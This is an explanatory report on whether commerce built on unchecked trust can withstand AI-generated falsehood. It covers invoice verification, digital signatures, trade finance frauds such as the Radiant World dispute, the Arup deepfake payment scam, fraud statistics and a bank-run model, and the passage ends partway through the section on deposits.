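# Information integrity as critical infrastructure: can systems built on trust withstand falsehood produced at scale by AI?

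## What information integrity means and why people accept claims unchecked

Information integrity is the condition in which the information people rely on is accurate, unaltered and traceable to its source. The phrase comes from computer security, where it described the state of records in a database. Governments and international bodies have since applied it to news, social media and public debate. Commerce also depends on information integrity, because firms pay, lend and ship goods based on documents and messages that they mostly do not verify. Generative AI has made convincing documents, voices and images cheap to produce.

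Suppose an accounts clerk at a hospital receives an emailed invoice for 40 infusion pumps, with $62,000 payable within 30 days to the bank account printed at the bottom. To pay it, the clerk has to accept that the supplier sent the email, that the account belongs to the supplier, that someone at the hospital ordered the pumps, that the price matches the contract, and that the pumps exist and arrived. A careful hospital compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, which accountants call three-way matching. This catches many errors, but it only checks documents against other documents. The delivery note is itself a claim, made by a storekeeper who may have counted boxes without opening them. The bank details are even harder to check. Calling the number on the invoice proves nothing, because anyone who forged the invoice would also have chosen the number.

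In a payment, trust means acting on a claim without checking it. The United Nations' *Global Principles for Information Integrity* (2024) uses the word differently, to mean people's confidence in the sources and reliability of their information. A clerk who doubts an invoice but pays it because the books close tonight has trusted it in the first sense, and the payment is all a fraudster needs. A clerk who calls the supplier first, on a number from the original contract, has not trusted the invoice in that sense, even if he feels sure it is real.

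The person, firm or machine that acts on someone else's claim is the relying party. Engineers coined the term for digital certificates (explained below), and IDESG's *Relying Party* page quotes an internet standard that describes a recipient "who acts in reliance on that certificate". The *relying party* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary adds the usual purpose, which is to process a transaction or grant access to something. Microsoft defines a relying party as a person or computer that uses a certificate to make a security decision, which would include accounting software that pays without a clerk. A relying party also has to choose its own level of care. In the rules for Britain's smart energy meters, Smart Energy Code Company's *Relying Party* entry makes that party responsible for deciding "whether or how" to check a certificate. The hospital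 has much the same choice about checking its invoice.

Hospitals and other buyers have decent reasons for checking so little. The supplier's last sixty invoices were good, and the bank presumably identified the account holder when it opened the account. If the pumps turn out to be faulty, the hospital can sue under the contract. Checking also takes staff time and would achieve nothing on most invoices. But these reasons concern invoices or the supplier in general, not the particular file on the clerk's screen, so relying on them works as long as forgeries are rare. The National Science and Technology Council's *Roadmap for Researchers on Priorities Related to Information Integrity Research and Development* (2022), a White House research plan, states that opportunities for fraud emerge when people and companies cannot tell trustworthy information from manipulated information.

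### Rival definitions of information integrity

Computer security defines integrity most narrowly. According to NIST's *data integrity* entry, data has integrity if nobody has altered it without authorization since it was created, transmitted or stored. An invoice with a false price passes this test if the price is the one the sender typed. The US statutory definition in NIST's *integrity* entry is slightly broader. It covers improper modification and destruction, as well as authenticity and "non-repudiation", which means that the sender cannot later deny having sent the message. The same entry includes an odder definition from satellite navigation, where integrity measures how far users can trust a signal to be correct and includes the system's ability to warn them in time when they should not use it. By that definition, a system that warns users when it fails has more integrity than one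 that fails silently, which is also relevant to payments.

International bodies now define information integrity much more broadly than the security field does. A 2023 UN policy brief still defined it as "the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information", which is close to the security definition. A year later the United Nations described it as entailing "a pluralistic information space that champions human rights", together with peaceful societies and a sustainable future. The Bot Populi essay *UN Global Principles on Information Integrity*, a civil society critique, calls the term highly contested and notes that critics of the 2023 wording thought it focused too much on individual pieces of information.

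The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Information Integrity* (December 2024) treats integrity as the result of an information environment that gives people access to accurate, reliable, evidence-based and plural sources, so that they can make informed choices and exercise their rights. It limits "information" to content that reaches the general public or a large group, which excludes a private invoice or a phone call that imitates a finance director's voice.

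Yadav, Wanless and Lai (2026) give the fullest criticism of this vocabulary in *Multilateral Efforts on Information Integrity*. They reviewed eight multilateral initiatives and then 48 documents, published between 2000 and early 2024, that use the term. Only 30 of the 48 define it. Those definitions draw on 36 criteria, 20 of which appear just once. Accuracy is the most common, in 23 definitions, followed by reliability in 13. Only six documents explain what their criteria mean. The sample came from Google searches, so the exact counts do not carry much weight, but the official definitions alone show that the term is used inconsistently.

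Their more important objection is that many of the definitions mix attributes of information (accuracy, completeness) with the results that people hope to get from it (citizens make informed choices, democracy works better). A government that adopts such a definition cannot easily say what it should measure. They imagine one initiative that demands stricter regulation of news accuracy while another defends news outlets against political restriction, both in the name of information integrity. They recommend treating the integrity of information, the integrity of the surrounding environment and the desired outcomes as three separate subjects, and starting with a short list of attributes for information itself.

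This partly revises an earlier position. *What Does Information Integrity Mean for Democracies?* (Yadav and Lai, 2024) had proposed adding fidelity, safety and transparency to the original three attributes, because a company can order corrections to its own database, while an open society has to ask who is making the corrections. That argument still holds for public debate but has less force for an invoice, where both parties agree on what a correct account number is. The OECD conceded in a 2024 report that a more uniform understanding of "information integrity" might help with measurement and policy.

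The most useful official definition for commerce is probably the one in NIST's 2024 profile of generative AI risks, which adapts the White House roadmap. It describes high-integrity information as accurate and reliable, with "a clear chain of custody" and evidence that lets people link it to its original source. People can also form reasonable expectations about when the information will stop being valid, which matters for things like a credit report or a price quotation. This definition applies to private documents as readily as to news stories and does not require a plural media. The official wording may change, because in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the profile's parent document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), and NIST lists a revision as in progress.

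### Unaltered, correctly attributed, authentic, true

Even a good definition bundles together properties that can fail separately.

A file is *unaltered* if it is the same, bit for bit, as when its author finished it. If a criminal breaks into the supplier's mailbox, changes the account number on a waiting invoice and sends it on, a comparison with the original would show the alteration.

A file is *correctly attributed* if the named source issued it. If a criminal writes a new invoice under a supplier's name and delivers it intact, the invoice is unaltered but wrongly attributed.

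*Authenticity* means that a thing is what it is presented as. Suppose the supplier emails a photograph of a full warehouse to show that the pumps are in stock. The file is intact and the supplier did take the picture, but it was taken three years ago at another site, so it is not an authentic photograph of this month's stock.

Finally, a claim is *true* if it matches the facts. The supplier's own billing system may issue an invoice for 40 pumps when only 36 left the factory. That invoice is unaltered, correctly attributed and authentic, but the quantity on it is false.

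The hospital mostly needs to know whether a claim is true. Technology is best at detecting alteration, fairly good at attribution, and progressively weaker beyond that. Provenance, the recorded history of a file (who or what made it, when, and how it changed), can expose the old warehouse photograph if the record includes a trustworthy date and place, but it cannot verify the number of pumps. Missing provenance doesn't make a claim false either, since an anonymous photocopy may be accurate.

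### Hashes, signatures and certificates

To detect alteration, software first computes a hash, a short string of fixed length, from the file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any file, from a one-line email to a feature film, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of the account number flips about half of the bits, so the new hash looks unrelated to the old one. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, and nobody has published two different files that share one, so in practice matching hashes mean identical files.

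A hash alone does not stop a forger, who can alter the invoice, compute a fresh hash and send both. The hospital needs something the forger could not have made. A digital signature supplies it, in the following steps:

1. The supplier's software generates a pair of mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the supplier keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have.
2. To sign the invoice, the software computes its hash and combines the hash with the private key. The result is the signature, which travels with the file. NIST's *Signatory* entry gives the name for whoever does this.
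3. The hospital's software computes the hash of the invoice it received and tests that hash against the signature and the supplier's public key.

The test succeeds only if the invoice is unchanged and the signature came from the matching private key. This holds as long as the supplier keeps the private key secret and nobody can work it out from the public one.

The test cannot show whose key it was. Anyone can generate a pair of keys in a moment and put the supplier's name on them. *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications*, a NIST guide by Barker, lists the assurances behind a valid signature, including assurance that the owner of the keys possesses the private key and assurance of who that owner is. Arithmetic can confirm possession, but somebody has to confirm identity by looking at evidence about the world, such as a company registration.

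That somebody is a certificate authority, or certification authority (CA). It checks who an applicant is and then issues a certificate. NIST's *certificate* entry describes a certificate as a set of data that identifies a public key and its owner and carries the CA's digital signature, "thereby binding the public key to the owner". Certificates usually have an expiry date. If a thief steals the private key before then, the CA can revoke the certificate, but this protects only relying parties whose software checks for revocation.

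The hospital's software must now also check the CA's signature, which requires the CA's public key. A higher CA may vouch for that key, and another CA may vouch for the higher CA's key. The chain has to end somewhere, and it ends at a trust list, which is a list of issuers that came with the software and that the hospital accepts without checking.

Signatures still require people to act on unchecked claims, but they move that trust from thousands of separate invoices to a small number of certificate authorities (CAs). This leaves far fewer things to trust, but makes each CA a much more attractive target. The C2PA standard uses the same method for photographs, video and other media. A valid signature shows where a file came from and that it hasn't been altered since it was signed, but not that its contents are true. An honest supplier's signed invoice will pass every test even if the four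 pumps it bills for are missing.

### Critical infrastructure in law and policy

Infrastructure law already covers some of these arrangements. In the United States, "critical infrastructure" has a fairly exact legal meaning, which the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces to an act passed shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The definition is based on the consequences of loss. It covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual", so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

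Officials found the test hard to apply. A federal database of important assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top tier. Partly because of this difficulty, policy shifted from guarding individual assets toward keeping functions going, so that losing any one asset matters less. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which coordinates the work across 16 sectors of the economy, drew up 55 "national critical functions", defined by the harm that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would cause.

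The word "corruption" in the statute matters for false information. A payment system that promptly sends money to the wrong accounts is neither incapacitated nor destroyed, at least on an ordinary reading of the statute, but its function is corrupted.

European law defines critical infrastructure by the services that depend on it. The definition in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Critical infrastructure* entry, taken from a 2022 directive, covers any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for providing an essential service. The directive ties essential services to "vital societal functions or economic activities". A companion cybersecurity directive (European Union, 2022) applies to "trust service providers" of any size, including businesses that issue certificates. Some of the systems that support trust are therefore already regulated much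 like infrastructure, though the invoices and photographs that pass through them are not.

The legal effect of the label "critical infrastructure" varies from place to place. The European directive on critical entities sets minimum rules and provides for supervision. American policy has relied mainly on voluntary partnerships with private owners. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Department of Homeland Security ended the legal framework for confidential coordination with those owners in March 2025. A 2022 act requires certain infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents, but the rule to implement it was still open for comment in February 2026.

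Trade, payments, lending and markets all depend on parties that accept claims with little checking. The best tools these parties have can confirm where a claim came from, but not whether the source is telling the truth. Can such systems withstand convincing falsehoods that AI produces cheaply and in bulk? Would the kind and scale of the damage justify treating information integrity as critical infrastructure?

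## How trade finance relies on documents

In international trade, the buyer and seller are often strangers in different countries. The seller does not want to ship the goods before being paid, in case the money never arrives, and the buyer has a similar worry about paying first. Banks address this by paying the seller when they receive documents showing that the goods are on their way.

### A letter of credit, step by step

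Suppose the company that sells infusion pumps to the hospital buys $500,000 of small electric motors from a factory in Vietnam. They agree to use a letter of credit, a bank's written promise to pay the seller once the seller hands over certain documents.

1. The two companies sign a sales contract that fixes the goods, the price, the latest shipping date and the form of payment.
2. The pump company's bank issues the letter of credit, which lists the documents it wants. The factory can now rely on a bank's promise instead of an unfamiliar customer's.
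3. A bank in Vietnam checks that the letter really came from the issuing bank and passes it on. For a fee, it may add its own promise to pay, which makes it the "confirming bank".
4. The factory delivers a sealed container to a shipping line, which issues a bill of lading. This is a receipt for the cargo and evidence of the contract to carry it. It is also a document of title, meaning that whoever holds the original can claim the goods at the port of arrival.
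5. The factory presents the bill of lading to the confirming bank, along with its invoice, a packing list and any insurance or inspection certificates.
6. The bank has up to five banking days to compare these papers with the letter of credit. If they match, it pays.
7. The papers go to the issuing bank, which reimburses the confirming bank, collects from the pump company and releases the bill of lading. The pump company exchanges the bill for the motors.

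The factory may be paid while the ship is still at sea, even though nobody at either bank has seen the motors. The shipping line probably hasn't seen them either, since a bill of lading for a sealed container usually just repeats what the shipper declared.

Most letters of credit follow the UCP 600, a rulebook from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) that took effect in 2007. Article 5 provides that banks deal with "documents and not with goods, services or performance". Under other articles, banks must judge documents on their face and are not liable if the documents turn out to be forged.

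This rule makes letters of credit cheap. The bank's examiner only has to compare names, dates, amounts and descriptions, and doesn't need to know about motors or have an agent at the port. The rule also separates payment from disputes about quality. If the motors are defective, the bank still pays and the pump company has to pursue the factory, so the factory can safely borrow against the bank's promise.

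The same rule helps a forger, who needs only papers that match the letter of credit, which lists what they must be. Courts let a bank refuse payment if it has clear evidence of fraud in time, but banks rarely get that evidence in time. Euromoney's *Commodity price collapse fuels trade finance fraud* adds that a court order to stop payment in the importer's country binds the issuing bank there but almost never binds a confirming bank abroad, which pays the exporter anyway.

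Oil cargoes often arrive before their bills of lading, so the seller may present a letter of indemnity in their place, vouching for documents that will follow. Trade Treasury Payments' *Singapore Court rejects US$19 million deceit claim over letter of credit* describes a case in which the oil trader Zenrock defaulted and a bank, BCP, tried to recover $19 million from the company that had signed such a letter. The company replied that documents normally pass from one party to the next in a chain of sales, and that it had expected to receive them. The court rejected the bank's claim of deceit.

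### Invoice finance and warehouse receipts

According to ICC's *Business alliance sheds light on trade-based money laundering, ‘least understood’ financial crime*, banks provide traditional financing and risk mitigation for no more than 20% of trade. Much of the rest runs on open account, where the seller ships the goods, sends an invoice and waits for payment, often for one to three months.

Invoice finance lets a seller get its cash sooner. A lender might buy a $500,000 invoice for $490,000 and collect the full amount when it falls due. The debt the lender buys is called a receivable. In the "silent" form, the seller does not have to tell the buyer of the goods about the loan, according to The Straits Times' *Mizuho froze some commodity financing after Radiant World fallout* (2026).

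The lender's main evidence is therefore a document written by the party that wants the money. In silent financing, the lender also can't ask the buyer about the invoice without revealing the arrangement. Unsurprisingly, fraud seems to be more common in invoice financing than with letters of credit, a view that Trade Treasury Payments attributes to Ben Arber, who runs the technology firm Complidata. Global Trade Review's *Trade finance’s latest fraud problem* examined a series of smaller alleged frauds and found that all involved receivables and targeted non-bank lenders.

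A warehouse receipt works more like a bill of lading. The warehouse operator certifies that it holds, say, 1,000 tonnes of nickel, and the owner gives the receipt to a lender as security. The lender trusts that the operator has counted the metal and issued only one receipt for it, and that the receipt is real. In 2017 the French bank Natixis sued the broker Marex Spectron for $32 million over nickel receipts that it said were fraudulent, a charge that Marex denied, according to IBTimes UK.

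### Invented trades, double pledges and faked confirmations

In an *invented trade*, the borrower raises money on a sale that never happened. Bhinder (2026), a lawyer who has spent much of his career on trade finance collapses, points out in *Beyond fake invoices* that inventing a trade from nothing is hard, because the fraudster needs a seller, a buyer, a ship and a bill of lading that are all consistent when checked. He says it is easier to reuse real papers, for example by presenting an invoice that the buyer has already paid.

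Stenn, a British firm that bought receivables supposedly payable by blue-chip companies, collapsed in late 2024 owing about $1 billion. Many of those companies have since denied any relationship with Stenn's clients. *Stenn claims UK trade finance firm sold it fake invoices* (Atkins, 2026) reports one Stenn entity's claim that another financier, Jardine Norton, sold it 13 invoices that were not genuine. Some allegedly had the same numbers as real invoices that were for far smaller sums. Jardine Norton disputes the claim, which no court has yet tested.

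In a *double pledge*, the borrower promises the same goods or debt to more than one lender. The goods or debt may be real, and each lender's papers may look valid on their own. The best-known case came to light in 2014 at the Chinese port of Qingdao. Deutsche Bank quotes a report that the fraud raised 3.6 billion yuan (about $521 million) from 13 banks by repeatedly using the same cargoes as collateral.

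Hin Leong, a Singapore oil trader that collapsed in 2020, did both. In 2024, a Singapore court convicted its founder of cheating HSBC with invented oil sales. Global Trade Review's *ICC UK urges action on digitisation in “wake-up call” over fraud* groups Hin Leong with two other traders that failed in 2020, Agritrade and Phoenix. Each case involved allegations of forged documents or of the same documents going to several banks. Banks' combined exposure to the three companies was more than $5 billion.

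A *faked confirmation* deceives even a lender that checks whether the buyer really owes the money, because the borrower arranges the answer. The Japanese bank Mizuho says this happened to it in 2026.

### The Radiant World dispute

Radiant World is a Singapore-based iron ore trader that says it handled more than 80 million tonnes a year. Since the summer of 2026, several lenders and the mining and trading group Glencore have accused it of using fabricated invoices, contracts and emails to obtain finance. Radiant denies wrongdoing.

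Atkins (2026), in *Mizuho claims Radiant World faked Glencore emails*, gives the bank's account from a court filing. In June, Mizuho bought five receivables worth $95.5 million from Radiant, for iron ore that Glencore had supposedly bought. (The Business Times' *Singapore court places iron ore trader Radiant World under judicial management* (2026) gives $97.3 million.) On July 31, Bloomberg reported that Glencore and other large traders had stopped doing business with Radiant over alleged fake invoices. Radiant then emailed Glencore, copying Mizuho, to ask it to confirm that it would pay. Radiant later sent Mizuho what appeared to be Glencore's reply, confirming payment.

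Mizuho wondered why Glencore had not copied the bank into that reply, so it wrote to Glencore directly to thank it. Glencore answered that it had never received Radiant's email and had no record of the debts. It later told the bank that in its analysis the emails "were generated fraudulently". If Glencore's account is right, it took no part in the email exchange that Mizuho had read.

Another bank, Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, had found a problem months earlier, according to a court judgment described in *Intesa Sanpaolo suspected Radiant invoices before Mizuho, Deutsche Bank* (Atkins, 2026). In April, Radiant told Intesa that a buyer was struggling to pay and that Radiant would cover the invoices itself. Intesa found this odd because the buyer was a large global company that had just posted strong profits. It contacted all of Radiant's supposed debtors, and nearly all replied that they had no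 record of the invoices. Intesa went to the police on May 7, but the report was confidential, and Mizuho signed its own agreement with Radiant on June 11.

Radiant blames Glencore for its troubles. Radiant and a related company, Sapphire Minmetals, are suing Glencore for $2 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Radiant World sues Glencore for $2.5 billion in Singapore, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars). Glencore calls their claims "without merit". In September a Singapore judge appointed interim managers, citing a "prima facie pattern of fraudulent conduct" by Radiant's management. This assessment was preliminary, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore High Court judge tasks interim managers with probing suspected fraud* (2026).

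Confirmations have remained a problem. The Straits Times' *Obscure UAE firms hold key to Radiant World's US$1 billion in assets* (2026) describes four little-known companies that, according to Radiant, owe it a total of $329 million. When Bloomberg asked about the debts, Radiant's spokesperson sent screenshots of emails that appeared to confirm three of them. But the registered representative of one of those three companies, Milla Sky Trading, said he had never heard of Radiant. The Straits Times also carried a report that a trader at Vitol, another large commodity firm, had confirmed a Radiant deal that Vitol now denies. Lenders may therefore need to make sure they ask the right person at the right company.

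### How much of this involves AI

None of these cases shows AI in use. Qingdao and Hin Leong came before current AI tools. The allegations about Stenn involve recycled invoice numbers, and those reported against Radiant involve ordinary emails, invoices and contracts.

The trade press warns about AI, but mostly with hypothetical examples. In *AI-generated fraud*, Hoffman (2025) imagines a criminal who generates a full set of shipping documents for goods that never existed and collects on a letter of credit. The real case in the article is payment fraud by impersonation, in which a deepfake video call cost a multinational firm about $25 million. The article also reports a survey in which 49% of trade finance professionals expected AI to lead to more fraud in their field and 22% did not, but this measures their expectations rather than actual fraud.

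The fear that AI will aid fraud is reasonable, though. Inventing a trade is laborious because it takes a large set of consistent documents, which AI can produce with little effort. AI can also write a convincing reply that appears to come from a buyer. It matters less when a borrower pledges the same collateral to two lenders, because the documents can be genuine.

### The $50 billion estimate

Trade publications and software vendors often put trade finance fraud at about $50 billion a year. RegTech Analyst's *Inside trade finance fraud* takes its figure of "over $50bn annually" from a guide by Resistant AI, which sells document-checking software. But Resistant AI's *Trade finance fraud* also puts the cost of document fraud at up to $5 billion a year.

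Both numbers go back to a paper published by the ICC's British branch in October 2022 and co-written by MonetaGo, a company that sells fraud prevention. The paper assumed that 1% of a $5 trillion global trade finance market, or $50 billion, was susceptible to fraud, and that 10% of this amount would be lost, which gives $5 billion a year. The second edition, ICC Germany's *Shutting Fraudsters out of Trade* (2023), calls the $5 trillion portfolio "hypothetical" and states that no public data exist on the total cost. It also offers an alternative loss rate of 5%, which gives $2.5 billion.

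So the $50 billion was an assumed amount of lending at risk, which later writers misreported as an annual loss. Some retellings are also inconsistent. Trade Treasury Payments equates 1% of transactions with $50 billion but puts annual transactions at $25 trillion, 1% of which would be $250 billion.

The $5 billion figure is more sensible but still rests on two guesses. ICC Germany supports it by citing the $6 billion to $7 billion that failed companies in Singapore owed lenders, but that total comes from a few borrowers in an unusually bad period, and not all of it was due to fraud. A Bloomberg estimate quoted in ICC UK's *Shutting fraudsters out of trade* put potential losses to banks in Singapore at $9.26 billion from 2014 to 2020, or about $1.3 billion a year in one major hub. But lenders often record fraud as ordinary bad debt, which hides some of it. Losses in the low billions of dollars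 a year seem plausible, but nobody has measured them.

Fraud also does damage by driving lenders away. The 2022 paper estimated that the Dutch bank ABN Amro left a gap of $21 billion when it stopped financing commodities after the 2020 scandals. That is several times the paper's figure for annual fraud losses.

### Which remedies stop which frauds

The industry's main proposals are electronic documents, shared registries and better identification of companies. The Radiant dispute suggests also asking the buyer, which is simpler.

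| Remedy | Invented trade | Double pledge | Faked confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic transferable records | Only if it relies on a forged bill or receipt | Yes, for the same record | No |
| Registry of financed invoices | No | Yes, among lenders that take part | No |
| Company identifier with signing keys | Only if it uses a fake company or signature | No | Yes, unless an insider signs |
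| Asking the buyer directly | Yes, unless the buyer colludes | No | Yes, if the lender finds the contact itself |

A paper bill of lading gives control of the goods to whoever holds the original. An ordinary PDF cannot do this, because anyone can copy it. In 2017 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, published its Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records. The model law gives an electronic record the same legal effect as paper if a reliable system protects it from alteration and lets only one person control it at a time. Britain's Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 follows the same approach. The Act matters well beyond Britain because many shipping and commodity contracts use English law.

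Under such a system, a borrower who transfers a warehouse receipt to one bank loses control of it and cannot give it to another. A dishonest warehouse could still issue two receipts for one pile of metal. Holding an ordinary invoice does not entitle anyone to goods or payment, so the Act does not cover invoices and would not have helped Mizuho.

The industry has been slow to adopt digital trade documents. Global Trade Review's *Digital trade* (2026) describes fatigue after years of uneven adoption, and attributes this more to the difficulty of persuading users than to the technology. Many existing platforms cannot easily exchange data, and a software executive quoted in *Bespoke bank AI reignites digital trade fragmentation concerns* (Manders, 2026) expects AI to make this worse by making small, specialised applications quicker to build. Going digital also removes physical clues to a document's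 authenticity. Michael Byrne, who heads a banking law institute, told Trade Treasury Payments that experts used to sniff the paper to tell whether it had spent seven days at sea.

A registry can compare invoices without revealing customers' business. Each lender's software computes a hash from details such as the seller, buyer, invoice number and amount, and submits only the hash. If another lender has already submitted the same hash, the registry sends a warning. A borrower can evade the check by changing a detail or using a lender that has not joined.

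Singapore introduced checks for duplicate financing after the 2020 collapses. However, *Commodity-finance risks back in focus amid Radiant World scrutiny* (Tan, 2026) reports that lawyers and industry watchers see a bigger problem in establishing whether the trade is real. An invented invoice will pass the duplicate checks if it goes to only one bank. *Claims against Radiant World assets have doubled since 2025, filings show* (Mining Weekly, 2026) counted 21 creditors with publicly registered claims over Radiant's assets, but a registered claim does not prove that the asset exists either.

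Customer confidentiality rules and competition between lenders have hindered wider use of registries. MonetaGo's chief executive says lenders hesitate to join industry-wide schemes because they worry about client relationships and losing an advantage. He has an interest in lenders joining because his company sells such a service, but Intesa's confidential police report shows how little one bank may know about another's suspicions.

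**Company identifiers.** After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 countries backed a global system of legal entity identifiers (LEIs), 20-character codes that each refer to one legal entity. LEIs help banks tell apart companies with similar names and find their official records. Only a few million entities have one, while ICC Germany puts the number of companies worldwide at 333 million.

The code is public, so a forger can copy Glencore's LEI onto a fake invoice. A newer version, the verifiable LEI, links the code to digital signing keys held by people authorised to act for the company. If Glencore had signed its confirmations this way and Mizuho had insisted on a signature, a made-up reply would have failed the signature check. This works only if both sides use the system, and Hoffman notes that much of the industry still runs on PDFs, emails and spreadsheets.

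Intesa and Mizuho both uncovered the alleged fraud by writing directly to the supposed debtors. This is an out-of-band check, one that uses a channel the borrower did not supply. It needs no new law or technology, but it takes time and conflicts with silent financing. Mizuho stopped making new silent invoice loans in the Asia-Pacific region from September 23 to November 23, 2026, and during the pause it asked buyers to confirm that existing invoices were real. A source quoted by The Straits Times said the Singapore office had typically lent $200 million to $300 million a week this way. At that rate, the pause withheld roughly $1.7 billion to $2.6 billion of credit from clients including BP, Trafigura and Glencore itself.

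## How false information reaches payments, deposits and markets

A bank examining a letter of credit has up to five banking days to spot a forgery. People in other parts of finance have much less time. An employee who believes a false instruction can transfer millions in an afternoon, customers who hear a rumour can drain a bank's deposits in a day or two, and traders can move share prices within seconds of a false headline.

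### Payments: the Arup fraud

In January 2024, criminals used deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people's faces or voices, to take HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) from Arup, a British engineering firm. SCMP's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* says the fraud began mid-month, when a finance employee in Hong Kong received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and called for a secret transaction.

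The employee was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024). He then joined a video call where he saw what looked like the finance chief and other staff. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* puts the number at four to six people. The supposed finance chief spent most of the call giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. Police received a report on January 29 and told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that the criminals had made the fakes from YouTube video and audio.

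The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, adds that the criminals had recorded the meeting in advance, so nobody on the screen could respond to the employee. The fraudster ended the call under some pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message. Colman, who runs a company that sells deepfake detection, gives a more dramatic version in *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive*, in which the employee paid "after thorough discussion" with the fake colleagues. The police account is probably more reliable. It also describes a much simpler trick, since a recording is far easier to make than five fakes that can hold a conversation.

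Arup said the criminals had not compromised any of its internal systems. They didn't need to, because the employee could authorise payments himself and the banks received genuine instructions from their customer. The message had made him suspicious, but the call seemed to resolve his doubts. The criminals had supplied both, so the call was no better a check than phoning the number printed on a forged invoice. Calling the finance chief on the number in the company directory would probably have exposed the fraud. The 15 transfers were also spread over a week, which gave Arup and its banks several chances to notice.

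Colman describes a failed attempt to defraud the carmaker Ferrari, in which a caller used a clone of the chief executive's voice, including the southern Italian accent. The call ended when an executive asked a question that only the real chief executive could answer. Hong Kong's police recommend asking such questions, making a separate phone call, and asking the person on screen to turn their head. A head turn would have exposed a recording like the one Arup's employee watched, but it is a weak test for newer software that swaps faces live.

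Banks can sometimes freeze stolen money after it has been sent. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a team that asks them to do this. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents, and banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. In one incident, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The team had flagged that account a month earlier over a Missouri house purchase, so the receiving bank queried the transfer and the city's bank recalled it. Fraudsters can produce any number of fake emails, but they need bank accounts to receive the money, and accounts are harder to replace.

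### How much impersonation fraud uses AI

Official figures do not show that frauds like Arup's have become common. By the end of May 2024, Hong Kong's police had received three deepfake cases, including Arup's. In the other two, a gang used face-swapping to apply for HK$200,000 of loans, and a trading company lost nearly HK$4 million after a half-hour video call with a fake boss. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026) reports that police recorded no deepfake scams from January to May 2026. They recorded 38 email scams in those months, compared with 128 in all of 2025.

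These counts miss cases that victims do not report or recognise. For some crimes, the police do not count AI use at all. The Hong Kong government says the city's police keep no such figures for blackmail because AI is a tool for committing the offence, not a separate category of crime.

In 2025, the FBI began tagging complaints that refer to AI. The category closest to the Arup fraud is business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier, or breaks into their email, to redirect a payment.

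| Type of fraud reported to the FBI, 2025 | Total losses | Losses in complaints that refer to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| All crimes | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The real shares are probably higher. A victim can recognise a strange video, but a well-written email looks the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The FBI says many investment victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. But some people may blame AI for an ordinary lie. The business email figure comes from only 135 complaints, and a single fraud the size of Arup's would nearly double it.

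The loss totals are more informative than the AI tags. Losses to business email compromise rose 10% in 2025 but were only 3% above their 2023 level. Losses to government impersonation nearly doubled in 2025, from $406 million, but the FBI's data cannot show how much of the increase came from AI.

In Britain, by contrast, losses to two kinds of impersonation fraud fell in 2025. The figures come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, and cover payments that victims authorised themselves. Losses to "CEO fraud", where the criminal poses as a senior executive, fell by 53% to £5.6 million, across 197 cases. Losses to people posing as police or bank staff fell by 18% to £55.5 million. The report's table shows a smaller CEO fraud loss in 2020, £4.8 million, although its foreword calls the 2025 losses record lows.

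These figures don't separate AI from other causes, because UK Finance classifies scams by the story the criminal told, not by the tools used. British banks also check payees' names and must reimburse many victims, which may have hidden a rise in attempts. Still, if cheap deepfakes had already made it easy to impersonate executives, the figures would probably show some sign of it. Investment scams, by contrast, rose sharply in both countries, with British losses up 40% to a record £221.5 million. So far AI seems to help criminals more with deceiving many strangers than with imitating one boss, although the evidence is thin.

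### Deposits: why people run from a sound bank

A fraudulent payment requires someone to believe a lie, but a rumour can cause a bank run even if customers think it is false, because withdrawing their money may still be sensible.

Suppose a small bank has 100 customers with £1,000 each. It keeps £20,000 in cash and has lent out the other £80,000. The borrowers will repay in full over several years, but if the bank had to sell the loans today it would get only £60,000. In normal times every customer can have their money back. If all 100 ask for it today, the bank can raise only £80,000. It pays the first 80 people in the queue and the last 20 get nothing.

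Now consider a customer who is certain that the bank is sound. Moving her money costs her £2 in time and bother. If the others run, staying put leaves her with nothing, while joining them gives her an 80% chance of £1,000, which is worth £800. If *p* is the probability that the others run, she should move her money whenever

*p* × £800 > £2, that is, whenever *p* > 0.25%.

So a chance of one in 400 is enough. She only has to suspect that other customers are making the same calculation, even if she doesn't believe the rumour and thinks nobody else does either. In practice, the threshold is somewhat higher, because customers who stay usually recover part of their money eventually.

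The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig formalized this argument in 1983. In their model, a sound bank has two stable outcomes. Customers leave their money in the bank if they expect others to do the same, and rush to withdraw it if they expect a run. A false story can therefore start a run by making customers expect one. A denial helps only if customers think other customers will believe it.

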